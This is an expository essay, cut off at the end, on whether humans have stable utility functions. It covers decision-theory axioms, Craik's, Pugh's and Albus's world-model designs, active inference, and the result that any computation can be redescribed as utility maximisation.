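# Whether Humans Have Stable Utility Functions: The Argument from the Brain's Model of the World

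## What it means to have a stable utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choice, and much of economics rests on the assumption that each person has one and that it does not change. People have long disputed whether this is true. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe neoclassical economics, the mainstream tradition, as assuming that individuals have stable preferences that do not depend on context, and they hold that behavioural findings call this assumption into question. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, summarises those findings as showing that people's choices do not always reflect consistent, context-independent and stable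 preferences.

One argument for the opposite view is that the brain computes on sensory data, keeps a model of the external world and evaluates states of that world, so people do in fact have something like a utility function, which a good enough science could measure. Computation here means a process that takes in information, transforms it according to rules and produces a result, as a pocket calculator does with key presses. Sensory data are the signals that reach the brain from the eyes, ears, skin and other sense organs, including those inside the body. A world model is an internal representation, built from sensory data and memory, that the brain can use to predict what is or would be true. A person uses one when she knows, with the fridge door shut, that there is milk inside and that there will be none after breakfast. A world-state is a way the world might be, as her model represents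 it.

How much the argument can establish depends on what "utility function" and "stable" mean, and both terms have several meanings.

### From preferences to numbers

Decision theory starts from comparisons, and the numbers come later. A preference ordering is the ranking of options, ties allowed, that a person's comparisons between pairs of options generate. Four conditions on that ranking, which decision theorists call axioms, do most of the work:

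- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Offered tea or coffee, she can name the one she wants or truthfully answer that she doesn't mind.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa ranks tea above cocoa.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is crossing the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which means accepting a minuscule chance of death for a small gain.
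- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then putting B in the place of A in a gamble, with everything else unchanged, never makes the gamble worse. Someone who would sooner win a bicycle than a scooter prefers the raffle with the bicycle as first prize when the odds and the other prizes are the same.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than the tea example suggests. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether you would rather lose your hearing or your ability to walk. You may have no clear preference even after long reflection, and this need not mean you are indifferent. If you were indifferent, adding £10 to one option should make you prefer it, but it may make no difference.

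The money pump is a well-known argument for transitivity. Suppose someone will swap coffee for tea, then tea for cocoa, and will then pay a small sum to swap the cocoa for coffee. She ends up with the coffee she started with and less money, even though she wanted every trade. This is a reason to have transitive preferences, but it is not evidence that people have them. Experimenters have found people who violate transitivity and people who violate independence.

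If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity guarantee an ordinal utility function, meaning one whose numbers represent only the order of the options. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well, so ordinal utilities can't be used to weigh up risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with an example in which one coin toss has outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another has outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order and makes the averages 3 and 5, so the second toss then looks better.

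For distances between options as well as their order, decision theorists need a cardinal utility function, and the usual way to get one is through lotteries: options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, proved the central result in the 1940s. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on up to Oₙ, the expected utility is

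EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Suppose someone can spend an evening at a concert, at the cinema or at home, and prefers them in that order. She is indifferent between the cinema for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying at home. If we assign the concert a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since she is indifferent between the lottery and the cinema, the cinema also has a utility of 0.6.

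The same trick explains why the theorem holds. Continuity ensures that every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence lets us replace the outcome with that gamble in any lottery. Every lottery is therefore equivalent to a gamble with some overall chance of the best outcome, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the greater chance.

It also makes the claim testable. With utilities of 1 for the concert, 0.6 for the cinema and 0 for home, a coin toss between the cinema and home is worth 0.3, so she should find it exactly as good as a 30% chance of the concert and otherwise staying home. If she clearly prefers one gamble to the other, and she hasn't made a slip or changed her mind, then no function of this kind describes her preferences.

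The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With home at 1 and the concert at 5, the cinema would be at 3.4, and the predicted choices would be the same. Decision theorists call u unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that any other function that predicts the same choices has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Because the zero point is arbitrary, utilities of 1 and 0 don't make the concert "infinitely better" than an evening at home. Gaps can still be compared, since the step from home to cinema is one and a half times the step from cinema to concert on every permissible scale.

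Those gaps come from her willingness to gamble, and they need not match how much she would enjoy each evening. They also do not allow comparisons between people. Someone else could have the same three utilities but see the concert as the least bad of three poor options, while she would be thrilled to go.

Some complete and transitive preferences have no utility function. A car buyer might care about safety first and use price only to break ties, so that no saving ever makes up for the slightest loss of safety. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose safety varies continuously, and at every level of safety there is a cheap car and an expensive one. A utility function would have to leave a gap between the numbers for the two cars at each level, and the gaps for different levels could not overlap, since the buyer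 always prefers a safer car. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more levels of safety on a continuous scale than there are fractions, so no such function can exist. If the list of cars is finite, a utility function does exist, because the cars can be numbered from worst to best.

Lexicographic preferences over lotteries violate continuity even when there are only a few outcomes. For example, a person might refuse to accept any chance of death, however small, for any sum of money. Few people live this way, since even crossing a street carries some risk of death, but the example shows that a consistent ranking can't always be represented by a numerical utility function.

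### Three readings of the claim

If the woman with the concert tickets passes every test, then on the as-if reading an observer has learned only that she chooses as though she were maximising u. Nothing follows about what happens in her head. Economists have often been content with this, and Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended it by comparing the chooser to an expert billiards player who has never studied mechanics. Schwarz makes a related point in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The principle that agents maximise expected utility specifies which acts they should choose, given their beliefs and desires, but leaves open the internal processes behind the choice, which could be habit or a simple rule of thumb.

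On the mechanistic reading, a utility function describes quantities that the brain computes and uses. This is a much stronger claim, and choices alone cannot establish it. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) shows why. Suppose one chooser multiplies each prize's probability by its size and picks the gamble with the higher product. Offered an 80% chance of $10 or a 40% chance of $15, she compares 8 with 6 and takes the first. A second chooser never calculates a value for either gamble. She checks whether the gambles differ more, relative to their average, in probability or in prize money, and decides on that feature alone. The probabilities differ by 0.4 around an average of 0.6, or 67%, and the prizes by $5 around an average of $12.50, or 40%, so she decides on probability and also takes the first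 gamble. Piantadosi and Hayden prove that the two procedures always agree for gambles of this type, so an observer with unlimited data on such choices could not tell which one a chooser used.

Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a *Commentary* on their paper, objects that the trick works only for a narrow range of choices. Apple juice and orange juice differ in flavour, and flavour has no scale on which one is larger than the other, so the second procedure has nothing to compare. He thinks the chooser can compare the flavours only by computing how much she values each. He also points to recordings of neurons whose activity tracks the value of options, and contrasts them with the "as if" utility of economic theory. His objection limits the second procedure, but it doesn't make choice data evidence about mechanism, which is why he relies on neural recordings.

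Philosophers tend to hold a view close to the mechanistic reading. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic one, on which they only represent preferences. Okasha finds that philosophers typically hold the mentalistic interpretation and economists the behaviouristic one. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but that normative theory needs the behaviouristic one. The mentalistic interpretation differs from the mechanistic reading because a psychologically real utility might still be a judgement of the whole person, with no single quantity in the brain that corresponds to it.

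On the idealised reading, a utility function describes what a person would prefer if her errors and conflicts were removed. She can therefore have one even if her actual choices regularly violate the axioms. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi draws a similar distinction between actual and informed preferences, with drug addiction as one of his examples. According to Infante and colleagues, many economists respond to the behavioural findings by treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

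Much of the dispute comes from switching between these readings. Evidence of value signals in neurons doesn't show that the axioms hold, because a brain could compute values, use them to choose, and still make choices that violate transitivity. The theorem also doesn't show that there are value signals, since a person could satisfy every axiom by habit. Someone changes the claim if they first say that people in fact have utility functions and then answer each contrary experiment by appealing to what the subjects would have wanted on reflection.

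### Three senses of "stable"

A utility function may be stable in the sense that it stays the same however a choice is presented. Schwarz's textbook gives the example of an act that saves exactly 600 of 1,000 people in danger of death. "600 survivors" and "400 deaths" describe the same outcome, so a function that is stable in this sense assigns them the same number. Experimental subjects often favour the act more when the outcome is described as survivors rather than deaths.

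A utility function may also be stable in the sense that it stays the same over time, which is a matter of degree. An observer could measure a function that lasted for years and use it to predict behaviour much later, but one that lasted a minute would be little more than a record of one choice. Whether a function is stable also depends on how finely it divides up outcomes. Someone who wants soup before lunch and not after it has changed her ranking of "soup", but perhaps not her ranking of "soup when hungry" and "soup when full".

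Stability under changes of belief about the world is the sense that causes the most confusion. In the 1950s, Leonard Savage built a theory that separates belief from desire by assigning probabilities to states of the world, such as rain, and utilities to outcomes, such as a wet walk. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with numbers added, a walk without an umbrella has utility 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a walk with one has utility 0.7 either way. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 20% leaves the umbrella at home, since going without it has an expected utility of 0.8. After a gloomier forecast she puts the chance at 50% and takes the umbrella, since going without it now has an expected utility of only 0.5. Her choice changes because her belief about rain has changed, while her utilities for the outcomes stay the same.

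Most of the things people say they want are more like the umbrella than the dry walk, because people want them partly for what they expect from them. The model in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows for this by distinguishing the utility of a proposition, which depends on the agent's beliefs, from an intrinsic utility function over combinations of the things she ultimately cares about. If the woman in the earlier example hears that the film is dreadful, the utility of "going to the cinema" drops, but what she wants from an evening out may not have changed. To test this kind of stability fairly, we therefore have to look at what she ultimately cares about, which she may not be able to list.

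## The argument from the brain's model of the world

If people cannot list what they ultimately care about, an alternative is to look at how their brains arrive at choices. The argument from the brain's model of the world does this in six premises:

1. The brain computes on sensory data.
2. It uses the results to maintain a model of the external world.
3. It uses the model to predict what would happen if the person acted in one way or another.
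4. It evaluates the predicted states of the world, so that some count in favour of an action and others count against it.
5. These evaluations guide what the person does.
6. All of these are physical processes, and a good enough science could measure them.

Together, these premises yield the modest conclusion that brains evaluate represented states of the world, that these evaluations guide some choices, and that scientists could in principle measure the evaluations. The conclusion does little more than join the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

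The strong conclusion, that the evaluations form a single, stable utility function, requires further assumptions. The brain would have to place all outcomes on one scale, so that it could weigh staying dry against the bother of carrying something, and both against money. The evaluations would have to be consistent, so that the resulting choices satisfy the axioms, including those about gambles. They would also have to persist from one week to the next.

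An invented case shows that the six premises guarantee none of this. Suppose a man going out on a warm, showery day can take a raincoat, an umbrella or a hat. His brain predicts what each would be like and scores the results separately for dryness, coolness and convenience. From best to worst, the order is raincoat, umbrella, hat for dryness; umbrella, hat, raincoat for coolness; and hat, raincoat, umbrella for convenience. Offered any two, he takes the one that scores better on two of the three counts. So he picks the raincoat over the umbrella, the umbrella over the hat, and the hat over the raincoat.

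His choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three options can represent them. Yet all six premises are true of him. A neuroscientist could measure his three sets of scores and find that they stayed the same from year to year, without finding any single quantity that he maximises.

### Craik's small-scale models

The idea of a world model is older than the rest of the argument. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a version of it in 1896, when he described reasoning as mental experiments on a diagram (*What are mental models?*). In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) turned a similar idea into a hypothesis about the nervous system.

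Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. A model need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies to closely match the changing level of the sea. Craik thought that people reason in three steps. They translate external events into symbols, derive further symbols from them, and translate those back into events, as when someone builds a bridge to a design. He suggested that the sense organs turn events into patterns of neural activity, these patterns interact, and the outcome drives the muscles. A person can therefore try out a bridge mentally without the expense of building one and sending a train over it.

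Craik wrote that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and conclude which is the best. He said much less about what makes one alternative better than another, beyond noting that natural selection favours organisms whose reactions tend to preserve them. He offered the idea as a hypothesis, called the anatomical and electrical evidence for it scanty, and acknowledged that the mind may also work in other ways.

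A brain can also do well without a model in some cases. Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, a draft paper, derives what the fittest possible brain would have to compute. Given sensory data d, it would score each possible action a by

f(d, a) = Σ P(s) P(d|s) Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s, s′)

and perform the action with the highest score. The first sum runs over the states s that the world might be in, weighted by how likely each is and how likely it is to produce those data. The second runs over the states s′ that might follow the action, and v is the resulting gain in expected reproductive success. This looks a lot like expected utility, with reproductive success in place of whatever the animal wants. But Worden claims only that a fit brain has to choose as if it had done this calculation, which would be very expensive to carry out.

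A brain choosing between two actions on the basis of one sensory reading can just compare the reading with a few thresholds. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is darker than a certain grey doesn't need to represent rain. Worden argues that internal models become necessary when both the data and the possible actions are complex, as they are for an animal moving through three-dimensional space. The premises about modelling and prediction are therefore plausible for some choices and unnecessary for others, and experimenters have devised ways to distinguish the two kinds of choice.

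### Pugh's value-driven decision system

George Edgin Pugh set out nearly the whole argument in the 1970s. He worked on automated systems that drew up investment plans, production schedules and hypothetical war plans. In his experience, the harder the planning problem, the fewer designs were feasible, and the practical ones converged on what he called a value-driven decision system. In *Human Values, Free Will, and the Conscious Mind*, Pugh (1976) inferred that evolution had faced similar problems and had probably converged on the same design for the brain.

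Such a system has at least five components, and a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella would use all of them:

1. A data input system takes in information. She sees a grey sky and hears the forecast.
2. A data-processing system uses this to update her model of the world, which now includes a 40% chance of rain.
3. A search procedure looks for things she could do. It turns up two, taking the umbrella and leaving it.
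4. A simulation uses the model to project the consequences. If she leaves the umbrella she will have either an unencumbered dry walk or a soaking, and if she takes it she will be dry but have something to carry.
5. A value assignment algorithm rates these outcomes. With the same utilities as before (1, 0 and 0.7), leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6, so she takes it.

Pugh divided the values in the last component into primary and secondary ones. Primary values are the system's ultimate criteria, and its designer, which for the brain is evolution, builds them in. People experience them as the unpleasantness of pain and hunger or the pleasure of good food. The system develops secondary values itself as practical aids, and Pugh included moral, ethical and social principles among them. He argued that no system could choose all of its own values, because without a criterion to choose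 by, the selection would be random. This is a good reason to think that anything that makes real choices has some built-in criteria, but it doesn't show that those criteria are consistent with each other.

Pugh wrote that primary values are "not constant over time" but rise and fall in response to stimuli according to inherited rules. Hunger responds to a lack of food, and fear to a sudden noise or a stranger. He thought this evolved because no finite system can usefully think very far ahead in an uncertain world. A hungry animal eats without having to work out what would happen if it went a month without food.

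As with the soup before and after lunch, this is compatible with a stable utility function if the inherited rules are fixed and the outcomes include the person's bodily state. But the brain would also have to apply those rules to her bodily state at the time of the outcome. When someone plans Thursday's dinner on a Monday, the value she gives each dish ought to depend on how hungry she will be on Thursday. If it depends on her hunger on Monday instead, she will plan one menu before lunch and a different one after it, even though her beliefs about Thursday haven't changed. Pugh's account leaves open which of these the brain does.

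Pugh was also cautious about inferring values from behaviour. People consider only a handful of alternatives, so a suggestion can change what they do without changing what they value. If the raincoat in the cupboard never occurs to the woman with the umbrella, she won't take it, however highly she would have rated it. In his example from computing, a production scheduler was moved to a new machine that stored numbers with slightly different precision. Its schedules might match the old ones for a few weeks, but eventually a near-tie was resolved differently, and after that the schedules had little in common, even though the scheduler's design was unchanged. Pugh concluded that a science of behaviour could at most identify a plausible range of actions. This is compatible with the argument from the world model, since a scientist could measure a person's values and still fail to predict many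 of her choices.

### Albus and the list of values

James Albus, who worked on robots at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a similar design for brains and machines. His *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991) divides an intelligent system into four elements. Sensory processing keeps the world model up to date. Behaviour generation proposes plans, the world model predicts their results, and value judgement evaluates those results. Behaviour generation then carries out the plan with the highest evaluation. Albus repeats this arrangement at every level of a hierarchy, from control loops that take a few milliseconds to plans for a whole day, and each node has its own value judgement module.

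Albus writes value judgement as a function, E = V(S), where S describes the state of the world, including the system itself. V resembles a utility function, except that E is a list of numbers, which can include separate entries for pleasure or pain, hope, fear, frustration and so on.

Which plan has the highest evaluation depends on how the entries in the list are weighted. Suppose taking the umbrella scores 8 for comfort and −4 for effort, while leaving it scores 5 and 0. If the two entries count equally, leaving it scores higher, 5 to 4. If effort counts half as much, taking it scores higher, 6 to 5. Albus suggests combining entries by weighted sums and says the weights may differ between individuals. A person would have the single scale that the strong conclusion requires if her weights were the same in every module and on every occasion, but nothing in the architecture ensures this.

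Albus also lets the value of a condition depend on how fast it is changing. In a simplified version of his formula with a single input s, the value is s plus k times the rate at which s is changing. If k is 1, a steady comfort level of 5 is worth 5, but one that is rising by 2 a minute is worth 7 as it passes 5. A warm room is therefore worth more to someone who has just come in from the cold than to someone who has sat there all day. A utility function could allow for this only if its outcomes included how the person got there.

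Neither Pugh nor Albus had much direct evidence that the brain contains these components. They reasoned largely from machines, and Albus says he proved few of his "theorems". Working machines show the design is possible, but only research on people and animals, including recordings from neurons, can show whether brains use it.

### Whether evaluation is separate from modelling

Pugh and Albus both treat evaluation as a separate component. Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, challenges this separation. It is part of his free energy principle, which holds that the brain works to minimise surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain's model gives to an observation, so less probable observations are more surprising. An agent can reduce surprise by revising its model to fit the world or by acting to make the world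 fit the model.

Preferences enter as expectations. Friston and three colleagues explain in *Active inference* (2019) that they replace the usual reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, a prior belief being a probability that the agent holds before the evidence comes in. They convert utilities into probabilities by the rule

P(o) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Apart from a constant, the utility of an outcome is then the logarithm of its prior probability. If the woman with the umbrella has a 90% prior for staying dry and 10% for getting wet, staying dry has a utility about 2.2 higher, because that is the natural logarithm of 9. She takes the umbrella to make her expectation come true.

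If preferences were ordinary expectations, there would be no line between what a person believes and what they want, so it would make no sense to ask whether their utilities stay the same when their beliefs change. An obvious difficulty is that people can expect things they do not want. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) gives the example of someone born into poverty, who may be very likely to go without basic goods but does not want to. The usual answer is that evolution has given us the belief that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent a lot of time in them were less likely to reproduce.

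*The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) argues that reducing utility to expectation in this way fails for several kinds of decision. A cancerous sample is improbable in a routine cancer test, yet doctors want a test that rarely misses one, because a missed cancer can kill while a false alarm only leads to further tests. People have also died for political causes they had almost no chance of winning. Defenders could answer that such people "expect" to be healthy or to be good fighters for their cause, but Hemmatian and colleagues reply that this makes the notion of expectation too vague to test.

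Hemmatian and colleagues use a restaurant example to examine a second way of doing without utility, which treats information as the reward. A diner can go to a familiar restaurant with decent food or to a new one that she thinks is equally likely to be great or terrible. She would learn more at the new one but avoid a nasty surprise at the familiar one. They argue that nothing in the theory settles which matters more unless it considers how good the food is. They trace the failures of these approaches to a feature of brains, which they say have two connected but different systems, one for representing real and imaginary worlds and the other for evaluating them. The argument from the world model relies on this distinction.

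Gershman's earlier paper provides a basis for a reply. He points out that the theory agrees with ordinary decision theory as long as the modeller may choose prior probabilities to match the utilities. In the restaurant case, suppose the diner's prior is 60% for great meals, 30% for decent ones and 10% for terrible ones. An active inference agent scores an action by the average log probability of its outcomes plus the information it expects to gain. The new restaurant scores −1.41 for its outcomes and 0.69 for the information gained by resolving a fifty-fifty uncertainty, for a total of −0.71 after rounding. The familiar one scores −1.20 and provides no new information, so she tries the new place. With a prior of 50%, 49% and 1%, the new restaurant scores −1.96 in total and the familiar one −0.71, so she chooses the familiar one.

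So active inference can handle the example, but only because the prior represents how much she likes each kind of meal, not how likely she is to eat it. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that researchers often write P(o) both for the agent's preferences and for the probability of observations under its model, although in most cases the two differ. Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by treating preferences as a separate target distribution. Hemmatian and colleagues exempt models with an independent preference distribution from their criticism, since those models no longer reduce evaluation to prediction. On this reply, active inference can still model choice, but it gives up the claim that evaluation is just prediction, which would have threatened the argument from the world model.

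Some proponents make the reverse claim, that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, finds that their examples don't establish this. In one, an agent stands at a fork with a reward down one arm and a penalty down the other, and can first visit a cue that reveals which is which. It has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. An agent that maximises expected utility over both moves would check the cue first, because doing so is worth 1, while guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Proponents had described an agent that maximises expected utility as indifferent to the cue. Kuhn also shows that the two theories are closely related. An expected-utility agent with a limited capacity to deliberate makes the same choices as an active inference agent when both can see the state of the world, and slightly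 different ones when they can't.

In Kuhn's version of active inference for a fully visible world, the agent tries to match the probabilities of outcomes to its preference distribution. Suppose a walker's distribution is 50% for the park and 50% for the river, so that she likes them equally. Tossing a coin between them matches this distribution perfectly, while choosing either one for certain matches it poorly. She therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either walk, which violates the independence axiom. Even if her preferences were encoded in her brain and never changed, they would not give her a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over walks.

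Hemmatian and colleagues insist that utility is real and has a basis in the brain, but they don't support the strong conclusion either. They hold that people construct utility in each context from their goals, their needs and the constraints of the task. They also think utility has several dimensions, so reducing something like welfare to a single number loses an immense amount of information.

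## Why every computation can be described as maximising something

If people construct utility afresh in each context, showing that the brain evaluates things falls far short of showing that a person has a utility function. A shorter argument avoids this gap. It needs only the first premise, that the brain computes, because a utility function can describe anything that computes its choices. This is true and simple to prove, but the same proof applies equally to a thermostat.

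### The construction

The proof often comes up on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A post there, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, conceded that someone could in principle model a person's preferences with an "insanely complex" utility function, but argued that other models of human choice are more useful. In the discussion below it, a commenter with the username timtyler replied that the function need not be complex. The recipe starts with any model of the agent that takes in sensory data and outputs actions, whether or not the model mentions values:

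1. Feed the current sensory data into the model and note which action it outputs.
2. List every action the agent could take at that moment.
3. Assign utility 1 to the action from step 1 and utility 0 to all the others.
4. Perform the action with the highest utility.

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off otherwise can be described as maximising utility. At 17°C, a model of the thermostat outputs "on", so "on" gets a utility of 1 and "off" gets 0. At 22°C, the model outputs "off", so the utilities are swapped. A device that always chooses the action with the highest utility then sends the boiler the same signals as the original thermostat. The same method works for a chess program, a worm or a person, as long as someone has a computable model of each.

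One commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey's version, in a draft of his paper *Learning What to Value* (2011), avoids this problem by assigning utilities to whole histories of what an agent observes and does. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one the original agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise, so a maximiser has to copy the agent at every step. Dewey had wanted to find behaviour that all maximisers of this kind share, but he concluded that there is none, because every agent can be described as one.

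### The Texas sharpshooter

A critic on the forum named the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. In the recipe, the model has already produced "on" before any number appears, and the boiler would behave the same way if we deleted steps 2 to 4. The result therefore doesn't help explain why the heating came on, as we would expect a utility function to.

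A broken thermostat makes the problem clearer. Suppose it is stuck, and leaves the heating on in a heatwave. At 35°C a model of the stuck thermostat outputs "on", so "on" gets 1, and the stuck thermostat is a perfect maximiser too. Compare a function that rates temperatures by how close they are to 20°C:

u(T) = −|T − 20|

This description fits the working thermostat fairly well, but it is false of the stuck one, because turning the heating off would have brought the room closer to 20°C. Unlike the function from the recipe, it could turn out to be wrong.

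Defenders of the construction answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that the model exists before the action. If a good model of a woman buying lunch predicts that she will buy soup, the version with utilities attached predicts the same. Critics therefore go too far when they say that the construction can't predict anything, although its predictions come entirely from the original model.

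The numbers do affect what the new device does, so critics also go too far when they call them irrelevant. If someone swapped the 1 and the 0 in its memory after step 3, it would turn the heating off. But the new device is a replica, and the thermostat on the wall contains no such numbers. Similarly, we learn nothing about what is in a person's head from the fact that an engineer could build a utility maximiser to imitate her.

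In the same discussion, timtyler also defended the construction for its generality. Utility functions can represent any computable agent, much as a universal computer can run any program, so they provide a common framework for comparing humans with machines and for applying general theorems. They are that general, but the benefits are doubtful. The recipe assigns a miser and a philanthropist each 1 for whatever he does and 0 for everything else, so the two functions differ only because the men behave differently, which we knew already. The theorems don't help much either. The recipe guarantees only that some function over histories exists, but to predict that someone will pay more for insurance than she can expect to get back, an economist needs a function over the buyer's wealth in which each extra pound adds less than the last.

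The construction refutes the claim that human behaviour is incompatible with every utility function, whatever the function takes as its input. It also shows that such a function need not be much more complicated than the best alternative model, because the construction adds only a few lines. But it doesn't support even the modest conclusion, since it applies equally to a thermostat, which has no model of the world to evaluate. It also guarantees stability trivially. In Dewey's version, one function covers the agent's whole life, so it never changes, even if she reverses all her preferences every morning.

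### Redescribing the outcomes

Adding detail to the outcomes is a less obvious way to get the same result. Commenters on Peter de Blanc's LessWrong post *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) discussed a traveller who prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California, and California to Alaska. No utility function over the three places can represent this cycle.

A person's preferences might depend on where she is. She would rather be in Alaska when she is in Boston, in California when she is in Alaska, and in Boston when she is in California. She will drive in circles forever, but a utility function that takes her present location as an input can represent her preferences, just as one that takes hunger as an input can represent those of someone who wants soup only before lunch.

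Another commenter replied with a case in which she starts from Alaska every time. If she can stay or go to Boston, she stays. If she can stay or go to California, she goes to California. If she has to leave for one or the other, she chooses Boston. The defenders answered by making the options on offer part of the outcome as well. "Alaska when the alternative was Boston" is then a different outcome from "Alaska when the alternative was California". Her three choices now involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice, so we can give a utility of 1 to the three she chose and 0 to the three she turned down.

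This also works for the man with the raincoat, the umbrella and the hat, and for anyone else whose choices form a cycle. A cycle requires the same outcome to appear in at least two comparisons, which never happens once each outcome includes the list of options. The man could still lose money by paying for each swap.

She also becomes harder to predict. The same thread gives the example of someone who chooses Spain over Greece, Greece over Turkey and Turkey over Spain. We can't predict from these choices which she would pick if all three were available. If she had chosen Spain over Turkey, she would probably pick Spain. An ordinary utility function supports that inference because it assigns Spain the same number whatever the other options are.

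Some redescriptions are reasonable. A guest might take a biscuit from a full plate but leave the last one. She minds being greedy, so "eating a biscuit" is too coarse a description of what she is choosing. To separate such cases from the traveller's, the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to mind being greedy, so taking a biscuit from a full plate and taking the last one count as different outcomes. If the traveller can say only that the list of alternatives was different, both her trips to Alaska count as the same outcome, and her preferences form a cycle again.

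Schwarz argues against this rule, which Broome shares with another philosopher, Johan Gustafsson. Someone might pay to get x rather than y even though no difference between them could justify a preference. Under the rule, her utility function has to give x and y the same number, so she violates expected utility theory when she pays for x. Schwarz thinks the rule is wrong to fault her choice, because her desire is irrational but she acts exactly as she should given that desire. He concludes that there should be no substantial limit on redescription.

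Schwarz's position is reasonable if there is evidence about a person's desires apart from the choice we want to explain. Without such evidence, we could always invent a desire that fits the choice. But Broome's rule isn't much help in finding out whether people in fact have utility functions, because two experimenters who disagreed about which preferences are rational could agree about everything a person does and still disagree about whether she has a utility function. They could avoid this by fixing their description of the outcomes in advance and then checking whether the same function fits new choices.

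### Separating goals from mistakes

Even with a fixed list of outcomes, behaviour leaves a further question open, because people might not be good at getting what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divided an agent into a reward function R, which scores what happens, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The result is a policy π, a complete rule for what the agent would do in every situation:

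p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn π, and many combinations of p and R produce the same π. Suppose a woman always takes cake when she could have had fruit. Both of these explanations fit:

- Cake scores 1 and fruit scores 0, and her planner picks the option with the highest score.
- Cake scores −1 and fruit scores 0, and her planner picks the option with the lowest score.

Another planner ignores the scores and takes the cake, so it is compatible with any reward function. More observations would not help, since π already includes what she would do in every situation.

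Choosing the simplest explanation may not rule out the second one, in which a woman reliably gets the opposite of what she wants, even though it seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the second explanation is only two minus signs away from the first. They also showed that a short, fixed piece of code can turn any true explanation into a degenerate one. The code uses the true planner and reward function to compute what the agent would do, then gives a reward of 1 for doing that and 0 for anything else. The result, which is the LessWrong construction again, is at most slightly longer than the true explanation. It could even be shorter, because it doesn't have to separate what the agent wants from her mistakes.

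A smoker who says she wants to quit and then lights another cigarette may want cigarettes and be good at getting them, or she may want to be healthy and have poor self-control. People who choose the second explanation usually assume other things too, for instance that she means what she says and that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some assumptions of this kind and can't get them from observing behaviour.

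The result is a serious problem for the idealised reading, which depends on telling errors apart from wants. The argument from the world model is less vulnerable to it, because its sixth premise is about measuring processes inside the brain. A planner that searches for the best option and one that ignores the scores are different mechanisms, even if they always choose the same cake, and neuroscientists might be able to distinguish them. They would still have to decide whether a strong signal for cake means that she likes it or dreads it. Her taking the cake can settle this only if we already assume that she tends to choose what she likes.

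### Whether the mechanism matters

Many economists would say they don't need any of this. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of that attitude in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), with the example of an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he had measured the angles and solved the equations of motion. Friedman didn't believe that players do these calculations. He was confident in the equations because he thought that anyone who couldn't somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

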